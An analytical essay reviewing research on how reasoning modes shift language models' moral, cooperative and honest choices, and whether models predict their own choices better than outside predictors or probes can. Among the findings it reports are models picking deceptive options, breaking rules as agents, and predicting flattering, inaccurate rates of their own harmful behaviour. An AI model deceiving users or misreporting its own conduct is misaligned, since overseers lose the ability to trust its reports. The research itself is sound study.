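Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems and pandemic triage dilemmas. The prompt asked for a two-way verdict, such as whether an act is permissible, and then a short explanation. Each model's weights stayed the same, and only the provider's reasoning setting changed. Madur sampled each model three times per scenario in each mode and compared the majority verdicts.

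| Model | Verdicts that flipped (95% interval) | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% (0–3%) | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% (0–3%) | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% (2–11%) | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% (3–14%) | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% (4–15%) | 2,639 |

Some verdicts would flip even if reasoning had no effect, because the majorities of two sets of three samples can differ by chance. If a verdict has probability p, a set of three samples is mixed (not unanimous) with probability 3p(1 − p). The majority gives that verdict with probability m = p²(3 − 2p), so two separate majorities differ with probability 2m(1 − m). At p = 50%, the samples are mixed 75% of the time and the majorities differ 50% of the time. At p = 80%, the figures are 48% and 19%. The ratio of flips to mixed samples is highest at p = 50%, so chance produces on average at most two flips for every three scenarios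 with mixed samples.

Madur got mixed samples on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Seven mixed scenarios would probably account for one to three flips, and at most five. The 1% rates could easily be noise. The 8% and 9% rates probably aren't, although noise could produce rates as high as the lower ends of their intervals.

One weakness of this estimate is that Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature zero. A verdict that a model would give 51% of the time at an ordinary temperature then looks as stable as one it would give 99% of the time, but a tiny change in probability can flip the 51% verdict. More than three runs at an ordinary temperature would show how far the probabilities moved.

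The two lowest rates also come from the weakest tests. Claude wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, about two sentences, and Gemini's lowest setting reduces reasoning but doesn't turn it off.

Most of the flips came from scenarios where the models disagreed before reasoning. All five models gave the same immediate answer on 79 scenarios, and only four of those 395 verdicts changed after reasoning. The other 21 of the table's 25 flips were among the roughly 105 verdicts on the remaining scenarios, a rate of about 20%. A model's immediate answer was therefore a much poorer predictor of its final choice when the models disagreed. When they agreed, it was an excellent predictor, but any other model's immediate answer would have worked equally well.

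*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in four models that judged how far to trust a source. With or without reasoning, no model trusted sources with impossible statistics noticeably less than sources with valid ones. Reasoning changed how much a source's presentation affected the models' trust, and the size of the change varied by model.

### One model or two

Studies of cooperation report much larger changes, but many of them compare two differently trained models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested several such pairs on a public goods game. Four players each decide whether to contribute their money to a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally. A player gets back only half of their own contribution, so an individual earns more by keeping the money, but everyone ends up richer if all contribute. The table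 gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model contributed.

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 | Yes |

The drop is smallest in the only comparison that isolates the reasoning. A predictor that forecast Claude's choice after reasoning from its choice without reasoning would have been right about 93% of the time. Reasoning still affected how Claude divided money with another player when it could choose any split. It gave away 41% without reasoning and 32% with it.

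Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps, which reduced its cooperation from 96% to 33% when it used 15 steps. The model's weights stayed the same, but the prompt changed because it included the steps. GPT-4o had generated them from the original question, and in one trial the last step included "ensure self-interest", which could lower cooperation by itself.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a 15-round version in which they could pay to reward or punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 of their 20 tokens per round, while the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. But one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning effort, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its contributions also became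 more extreme. From low to high effort, the share of contributions of five tokens or fewer rose from 7% to 30%, and the share of 15 or more rose from zero to 66%.

More recent reasoning models don't show the same general fall in cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Three older models without built-in reasoning cooperated 43% to 57% of the time, and three newer reasoning models cooperated 52% to 57% of the time. On average, the newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always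 defected.

De Melo and colleagues point out that the two groups also differ in size and training. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask the older ones to do so in the main runs. In a separate game where cooperating is always the better choice, the newer models, even with reduced thinking budgets, outperformed the older ones, so some of the difference probably comes from training. The researchers say that switching reasoning on and off in the same model would be a cleaner test.

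*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests two models with thinking on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Cooperation differed much more between model generations, rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Even with thinking off, the models wrote some visible text while deciding, so these results compare less reasoning with more. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning did not uniformly end the larger models' tendency to cooperate against their own interest.

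Such comparisons aren't possible for every current model. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be turned off, and Madur left out Gemini 3.1 Pro for a similar reason.

### Consistent shifts and case-by-case reversals

If reasoning always pushes choices in the same direction, a predictor can correct for that shift without simulating the reasoning. In a hypothetical example, two models each choose whether to cooperate or defect on 100 prompts, once immediately and once after reasoning.

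| Immediate answer | Model A reasons, then cooperates | Model A reasons, then defects | Model B reasons, then cooperates | Model B reasons, then defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Defect | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Reasoning changes 40 of each model's 100 choices, so the immediate answer correctly predicts the final choice 60 times for both. All of Model A's changes are to defection. A predictor with a record of A's past reasoned choices can forecast "defect" every time and be right 90 times.

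Model B cooperates on 50 prompts with or without reasoning because its changes in each direction cancel out. After either immediate answer, the most likely reasoned choice is the same answer, so a predictor that sees only the immediate answer can't get more than 60 choices right. It would need other information, perhaps from the prompt's wording or a probe, to identify which choices will reverse. Average rates don't reveal these reversals, so Gemini 2.5 Flash could cooperate at nearly the same rate with and without reasoning and still reverse many individual choices.

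In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one. In one example, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. Six open models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning usually made honesty more likely, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. A predictor could learn this pattern and forecast honesty more often, but it would then miss the cases where the model still recommends deception.

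Cases where reasoning changes the choice are hard to identify. The sets of scenarios in which reasoning changed a model's choice from deceptive to honest had an average overlap of only 0.17 between models, where 1 means identical sets, so one model's reversals are of little use for predicting another's. Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash read a Gemma model's reasoning, cut off just before it revealed the decision. Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception, where guessing would get 50%. Deceptive recommendations were also much more likely than honest ones to change when the researchers resampled the reasoning.

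Part of the shift toward honesty appeared as soon as the prompt asked the models to deliberate, before they had written any reasoning. A comparison between modes can therefore mix the effects of the reasoning and the instruction. Mendi and Bent saw a similar side effect when they interrupted a model's reasoning.

In one scenario from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a hospital employee can report the actual average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, or falsely enter 29 and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs. When asked about the employee in the third person, OLMo-3-7B judged the honest entry to be right. But when it had to act as her and reply with only a single letter, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. Reblitz-Richardson then gave models up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or, as a control, to restate the situation without evaluating it.

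Compared with restating, reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which brought both models closer to their own judgments. The sizes of these drops aren't comparable because OLMo-3 usually ran out of tokens before it finished. In Llama-3.1, reasoning left the norm-breaking option with 30% of the probability it had after restating, and with 32% when the scenario had no incentive to break the norm. The figures for OLMo-3 were 72% and 73%. A predictor could learn such a regular shift and may not need much reasoning to reproduce it, since adding one sentence that named the norm to OLMo-3's restatement had about a third of the effect.

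The direction of a shift can still be a poor guide to individual choices. Reblitz-Richardson also had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which following a written approval rule lets an absent person be harmed, while openly breaking it prevents the harm. A third option, contacting the approver, follows the rule but comes too late to prevent the harm. The table shows how GPT-OSS-20B chose in 258 of these scenarios.

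| Choice without reasoning | Follows the rule after reasoning | Contacts the approver after reasoning | Breaks the rule after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Contacts the approver | 27 | 55 | 9 |
| Breaks the rule | 42 | 44 | 54 |

Reasoning reduced the number of times the model broke the rule from 140 to 65. Of the 44 choices that switched directly between following and breaking the rule, 42 switched to following it. Anyone who knew this could correct a forecast of how often the model breaks the rule.

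The immediate answer matched the reasoned choice in only 124 of the 258 cases (48%). Knowing the whole table would not help a predictor forecast individual scenarios any better than repeating the immediate answer, because in every row the most common reasoned choice is the same as the immediate answer. Always guessing that the model contacts the approver would be right 42% of the time.

Some of the 134 changes may be noise, because each reasoned choice comes from a single rollout. The forced letters are also an imperfect measure of what the model does without reasoning. In a separate check under matched conditions, they agreed with its sampled answers only 77% of the time. A second reasoned run on each scenario would show how many choices differ between two reasoned runs.

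## Whether the model itself or another model predicts the choice better

A model's immediate answer is a wrong forecast of its final choice whenever reasoning changes that choice. A predictor could instead ask the model what it will choose after reasoning, which might work if the model has some information about where its reasoning tends to lead. This would be a form of privileged access, meaning information about a model's own workings that the model can use but an equally informed outsider cannot. Researchers test for it by having both the model and a second model predict the first model's behavior, then comparing their accuracy.

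### Training two models on the same record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave this test its standard form. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Each example described a prompt and asked about some property of the first model's response. For instance, if that model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer to a question about the response's second character is "u". Both models had to answer without reasoning, and the researchers tested them on kinds of prompts left out of the training.

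| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage holds in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap either. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But the models did need the training. Before it, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time, about as often as a predictor that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Even after training, the much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

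Two other results are hard to explain without some kind of access. The training examples recorded only each model's most likely response, yet the models became better at forecasting how often they would give less likely ones. On one task, the average gap between Llama's forecast probabilities and the real ones fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while training GPT-4o on Llama's behavior reduced the gap in its forecasts of Llama only to 21.3. Binder and colleagues also changed how a trained GPT-4o behaved by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from a Claude model. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o itself, but afterward its forecasts matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%.

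None of these models was a reasoning model, and most of the responses were only a few words long. When the responses were longer, the models did no better than guessing the most common outcome at predicting whether a movie review they wrote would be positive, what they would name a story's main character, or how long a response would be. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when models predicted whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model. In that test, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time.

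Predicting a reasoned choice needs its own test. The choice comes at the end of a long text, as in the cases where forecasting failed, but a choice between two actions has far fewer possible outcomes than a character's name, and the model may already lean toward one of the actions.

### Forecasting the choice that follows reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Introspect-Bench, that includes such a test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two actions, A and B. The researchers kept the 196 on which three judge models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, disagreed strongly enough about which action to prefer. A model then received each dilemma ten times under each of three instructions.

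- Reason step by step, then state a probability for each action. The average over the ten runs is p.
- Without solving the dilemma, predict the probabilities that a future version of the model will state after reasoning. The average is p′.
- State the probabilities immediately. The average is p\*.

To compare these distributions, Naphade and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution p and a forecast q over two actions, it is

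KL(p ‖ q) = p(A) ln [p(A) / q(A)] + p(B) ln [p(B) / q(B)]

The divergence is 0 if the forecast equals the true distribution, and it becomes very large if the forecast gives almost no probability to something that happens often. If the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, a forecast of 50% each gives 0.19, and a forecast of 5% and 95% gives 1.91.

If a model can anticipate its reasoning, KL(p ‖ p′) should be smaller than KL(p ‖ p\*), where p is the model's distribution of choices after reasoning, p′ is its forecast of that distribution, and p\* is its immediate answer. Naphade and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's forecast had a much smaller average divergence than its immediate answer. They conclude that models have latent access to their later decisions, even when these differ from their first reactions.

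But a forecast can lower this measure just by being less confident. Suppose a model's reasoning always ends up favoring one of the two actions by 80% to 20%. Its immediate answer always gives 95% to one action, and the reasoning favors that same action in 70 dilemmas out of 100.

| Forecast | Divergence when it favors the right action | Divergence when it favors the wrong action | Average over the 100 dilemmas |
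|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate answer, at 95% | 0.14 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same picks, at 70% | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% for each action | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Stating the same picks less confidently cuts the average divergence by 73%. Forecasting 50% for every dilemma, which requires no information about any of them, cuts it by 71%. A model could easily sound less certain when asked to predict a future answer than when asked for its view, so the GPT-5.2 result could come from hedging alone.

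Researchers could check this by moving all the immediate answers toward 50% by a fixed amount, chosen on other dilemmas, and comparing them with the forecasts again. They could also count how often the immediate answers and the forecasts each favor the action that the model favors after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues report neither check, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 anticipated any reversals.

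They also averaged the model's stated probabilities instead of counting its choices, so their target is not quite a choice distribution. A model might write "60% for A" in all ten runs and still choose A every time if it had to act.

In one example from Qwen3-32B, the forecast and the immediate answer began to diverge at layer 60, where the instruction to forecast made the model spread its attention more evenly over the text. Substituting the forecast's attention pattern into the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the shift between them. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that wider attention leads the model to read the dilemma more carefully, as reasoning would. If they are right, the forecast may be just a better immediate answer that contains no information about the reasoning to come.

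### Self-prediction against prediction by other models

In the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). This figure appears to pool the dilemmas with three other tasks, such as predicting a particular word of a response or recognizing which of several similar prompts produced a text.

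The scores for each task suggest that the dilemmas contribute most to self-prediction's advantage. If the row labeled "Self Introspection" is the average of the models' forecasts of themselves, then self-prediction scored 68.7% on the dilemmas, against an average of 62.5% for the ten named models. By the same reading, it scored 39.1% on recognizing prompts, against 43.4%. GPT-5.2 isn't on the list of models for this comparison, so its forecasts of itself can't be compared with another model's forecasts of it.

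Even if a model does predict its own choices on the dilemmas better than another model does, it doesn't need self-knowledge to do so. Suppose two models make the same choice after reasoning in 80% of dilemmas, and each model's immediate answer matches its own reasoned choice 90% of the time. If both ignore the instruction to predict and just give their own opinion, each will predict itself correctly 90% of the time but the other only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, if the two kinds of disagreement are independent). Choosing dilemmas on which models disagree makes this gap larger. Another model could close the gap completely if it knew the target's immediate answer.

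Whether outsiders should get that answer depends on what privileged access means. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer.

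Song and colleagues tested the definition on sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Their answers were no more accurate than random guessing, and they were no better at judging themselves than at judging one another.

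Their definition concerns internal states, but it can also be applied to choices, where the result depends on whether the outsider can run the model. Anyone with Llama's weights can run it on "Near the summits of Mount" and read off the second character. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama for a forecast and is far more accurate than 48.5%. Binder and colleagues concede that one could run the model, so their result shows an advantage only over outsiders who have a record of Llama's behavior but can't run it.

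For a reasoned choice, running the model to the end takes much more compute than a one-line forecast, so the definition excludes it as a rival. The model's immediate answer takes about as much compute as the forecast, so it is a fair rival. The comparison Naphade and colleagues made with GPT-5.2 is therefore the right kind of test, once someone has ruled out hedging. That test may be hard to pass. When Madur switched reasoning on and off, the models' majority verdicts on moral scenarios changed only 1% to 9% of the time, so a forecast could improve only slightly on the immediate answer.

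### Forecasts about AI assistants in general

Binder and colleagues had to fine-tune their models before self-prediction worked. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) mostly tested models without fine-tuning them. They ran nine behavioral evaluations on nine models, testing three of the models both with and without reasoning. The evaluations covered behaviors such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while acting as an agent.

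Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measured how often each model showed a particular behavior in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. A predictor estimates the rate for every condition. Its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

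| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts itself from its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model predicts it from the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts itself | 0.24 |
| The model sees the exact questions and predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
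| Other models see the exact questions and predict themselves | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped the models considerably, but it made no clear difference whether they were predicting themselves or AI agents in general. The 0.35 is not directly comparable with a single model's forecast because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which usually reduces noise. In a more direct comparison that avoids this problem, a model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models.

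This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. They nearly do on questions that test ability, but on two evaluations in which agents must follow a company's policy, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. On those evaluations, models that saw the exact questions scored 0.11 and 0.22 when predicting themselves but −0.09 and 0.02 when predicting AI agents in general. This gap is not good evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' predictions about themselves did just as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only the start of these long interactions, so they may have had too little information to predict well.

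Asking a model about itself reliably made its predictions more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the questions. A forecast of what a model will do may therefore be less biased if the question doesn't mention that model.

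Turning reasoning on improved the self-predictions of two of the three models with that option, but their predictions about AI agents in general improved equally. Reasoning also changed the behavior being predicted. But Blandfort and Pawar used only low reasoning effort, so a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before predicting might do better.

They also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models got better at the specific kind of self-prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Binder and colleagues found the same effect, so they trained the second model on the first model's behavior after the first had been fine-tuned.

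Models can forecast their own refusals poorly, even though developers deliberately train them to refuse certain requests. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), models forecast whether they would answer about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. They then received the requests in separate sessions and judged whether their own responses had answered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts were right only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For nearly all the models, most errors were predictions that they wouldn't answer requests they later judged they had answered.

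Part of this may come from the method, since the models judged their own responses and forecasts in the wrong format counted as errors. But the direction of the errors fits the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found, if models treat refusing as the respectable choice. A predictor could correct for such a bias using only a record of the model's past refusals.

### Forecasting the effect of a change to the prompt

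Researchers can ask whether a certain edit to the prompt would change a model's choice, rather than what the model will choose. Forecasting this correctly requires knowing what the choice depends on.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports that even strong models mispredict their own behavior in simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. With a short misleading statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answers, both said no. Opus 4.7, asked to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, used an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also asked for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used one in all five. It had predicted that it wouldn't need a loop with either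 prompt.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three open models to answer such questions, which improved their overall scores. The training didn't consistently make a model better than other models at predicting its own behavior. A Qwen model could forecast a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model did. The exception was the pair of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where each model had an advantage in estimating how likely an edit was to change its own answer.

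*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to real user conversations. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, so the names had misled the model. The researchers collected thousands of such edits, measured their effects, and trained models to predict which ones would matter.

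Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and on data about each other to test for privileged access. In both cases, the other model predicted the choices as well as the model itself did. Two trained Qwen models also came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

Access to the target's internal state didn't help an outsider either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's activations, including an activation oracle like the one in Jo's car-wash experiment, but none of them made its forecasts better than the conversation alone did. The tools' output often described both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. This result isn't evidence against probes trained to predict a choice, because these tools produce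 general descriptions and weren't trained on the outcomes.

These results don't necessarily contradict *Looking Inward*. Models with 8 billion parameters may be too small for privileged access, as GPT-3.5 seemed to be. The questions also differ. A model needs only to work out its response to predict the second character, but it would have to work out two sets of responses and compare them to predict the effect of an edit. The evidence on planted hints, another kind of edit, is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues note that Binder's group found no advantage there but that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found one.

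### What the input alone reveals

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points to a simpler reason why self-reports can be correct: the prompt may contain the answer. The paper re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that had seemed to show that a model could access its internal states. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences, which it did better than chance.

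Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them. The classifier matched or beat the model's own accuracy. When they defined the groups so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the larger group.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment that is closer to a choice. The prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned in training, and the model had to predict which of three levels described how strongly its activations favored the learned fact. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

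Both experiments used labels that describe internal states rather than later choices, so they don't show that models can't forecast their choices. But they show that a model's self-forecast, like a probe, needs to be compared with a text-only classifier. Mendi and Bent's text-only classifier nearly matched their early probe, and a similar classifier could match a model's self-forecast.

### Explanations that help an outsider

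The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from a different use of the model's own words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make a decision and explain it, for instance whether a patient has heart disease. An outside model then predicted the decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. It made this prediction once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

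gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model explaining itself, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign of privileged access.

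Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all the outside predictors to the wrong forecast. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 controlled a car that would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It continued, explaining that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

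This is good evidence that a model's words contain information about how it decides. The result also held when the predictors read the model's written reasoning instead of its explanation. The result doesn't show that a model can forecast its choice before making it, because the predictors already had one decision by the same model on a nearly identical case.

The advantage of the target's own explanations over other models' explanations may not require introspection either. Another model that reached the same diagnosis may have relied on cholesterol while the target relied on age, so the other model's explanation points to the wrong feature. The target only has to name the feature it tends to rely on, which it will tend to use again in the next case. In some runs the target wrote the explanation before the decision, so the explanation could also have helped produce the decision, as written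 reasoning does.

Training models to explain their own behavior doesn't necessarily make them better at it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models this way, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### What a correct forecast says about the work of prediction

A model can correctly predict a choice in at least three ways, which differ in how much of the target model it has to simulate.

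| How the forecast comes about | What has to run | Where the forecast should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal self-simulation | The target's own network | Choices that take more computation than the forecast |
| General knowledge of how assistants behave | Any capable model | Choices on which models differ |
| Similarity between predictor and target | A model that tends to choose as the target does | Choices on which those two models differ |

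Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation explains their results. On this account, the earlier layers work out that the response would be "Fuji", and the later layers pick out the "u". This would explain why GPT-4o's forecasts tracked changes in its behavior, and why they failed for stories and reviews, which are too long to compute in one pass.

A small experiment by Naphade and colleagues fits the same account. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to certain prompts with particular words, chosen at random from a set of 50. The model then got better at predicting those words, although its training included no questions about itself. Asking about a prompt may be enough to trigger the response the model has learned to give.

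If a model predicts its own choice by simulating itself, a forecast made without reasoning can capture at most its leaning. The model can't fit thousands of tokens of deliberation into one forward pass, and Lloyd's theorem rules out a method of self-prediction that is both always right and always faster than deciding. A model that reasons before it forecasts can write out the deliberation it expects, but this is close to running a single rollout from a slightly different prompt, and one rollout is an unreliable predictor when the choice varies from run to run.

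Predicting from general knowledge requires much less simulation. The predictor uses the situation and what it knows about how AI assistants usually act, without running the target at all. This fits the results of Blandfort and Pawar, and it would explain how Opus 4.8 could match models that had trained on their own behavior. It can't explain the gap in *Looking Inward*, because there the outsider had 30,000 examples of the target's behavior in addition to its general knowledge. Such a predictor would also miss the cases in which a model behaves unusually.

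A predictor that relies on its similarity to the target works out what it would choose itself and assumes that the target will choose the same. A surrogate that imitates a model requiring more compute also relies on similarity. If the choice depends on long reasoning, the predictor may need to generate a complete rollout of its own, even though the target never runs.

A model predicting itself is then just the case where the predictor and target are most alike. This makes similarity hard to distinguish from self-simulation, because in both cases the model applies its own tendencies to the situation. But if similarity explains the results, it should also help other models predict the target. Their accuracy should depend on how often they make the same choices as the target, and an unrelated model that happened to make similar choices should do nearly as well as the target itself. Researchers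 could test this by having many pairs of models predict each other's choices and checking whether pairs that agree more often predict more accurately.

To tell self-simulation, general knowledge and similarity apart, researchers would need choices on which models differ. In Madur's study, five models gave the same immediate answer on 79 of 100 moral scenarios and almost never changed it after reasoning. On those scenarios, self-simulation, general knowledge and similarity would nearly always produce the same correct forecast, so only the other 21 could help.

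## What each kind of prediction costs

A predictor that generates its own rollout does far more computation than one that reads a model's state after the prompt. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how many choices there are to predict and how serious the consequences of a wrong forecast would be.

### Counting tokens

In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token a network processes. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its components, so only the parameters the token passes through, called active parameters, count. The computation a prediction requires is therefore roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens. For any one model, it is enough to count token-passes, each of which is one token going through the network once.

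A prompt token takes about as much arithmetic as a reasoning token but much less time. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains that this is because the network processes prompt tokens in parallel but must generate reasoning tokens one at a time.

As an illustration, suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before a very short answer.

| Method | Token-passes | Tokens written one after another |
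|---|---|---|
| Probe on the state after the prompt | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rollout stopped a fifth of the way through the reasoning | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| One full rollout | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Ten full rollouts | 91,000 | 9,000 in each |

Ten rollouts cost a little less than ten times as much as one because they can share the work on the prompt. (Stopping after a fifth is optimistic. Boppana and colleagues saved that much only on recall questions.)

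The count understates the cost of long rollouts, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones. By the formula in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a text of S tokens takes about

2LS(4d² + 2d·f + S·d)

operations in a model with L layers of width d, where f is the width of each layer's feedforward part. Only the last term grows with the square of the length. With d = 4,096 and f four times as large, it adds about 2% to the cost of the prompt and 20% to the cost of the full rollout.

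It is easier to pay for more rollouts than for faster ones. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 16 bits has to read 140 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token it writes, but one read can serve a whole batch of requests, so ten rollouts side by side can take little longer than one. Splitting the model across more chips speeds up each token at first, but the chips have to exchange results, and Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips each token takes longer. The fastest service he cites for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips, from 2024, wrote about 150 tokens per second. At that speed, 9,000 tokens would take a minute. A predictor that must finish before the real model acts needs either a head start or a shorter method, and by Lloyd's theorem no general method is always shorter.

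### When a probe pays for itself

Reading a probe takes little compute, but training one requires rollouts. If the probe in the example needs 3,000 labeled rollouts, generating them takes 3,000 × 10,000 = 30 million token-passes. Each prediction then takes 1,000 token-passes instead of 10,000, saving 9,000. The savings equal the compute spent on training data after 30,000,000 / 9,000, or about 3,300 predictions.

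| Situation | Training cost | Saving per prediction | Predictions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe replaces one rollout | 30 million | 9,000 | 3,333 |
| Probe replaces ten rollouts | 30 million | 90,000 | 333 |
| Probe replaces one rollout, and logs already show how 3,000 runs ended | 3 million | 9,000 | 333 |
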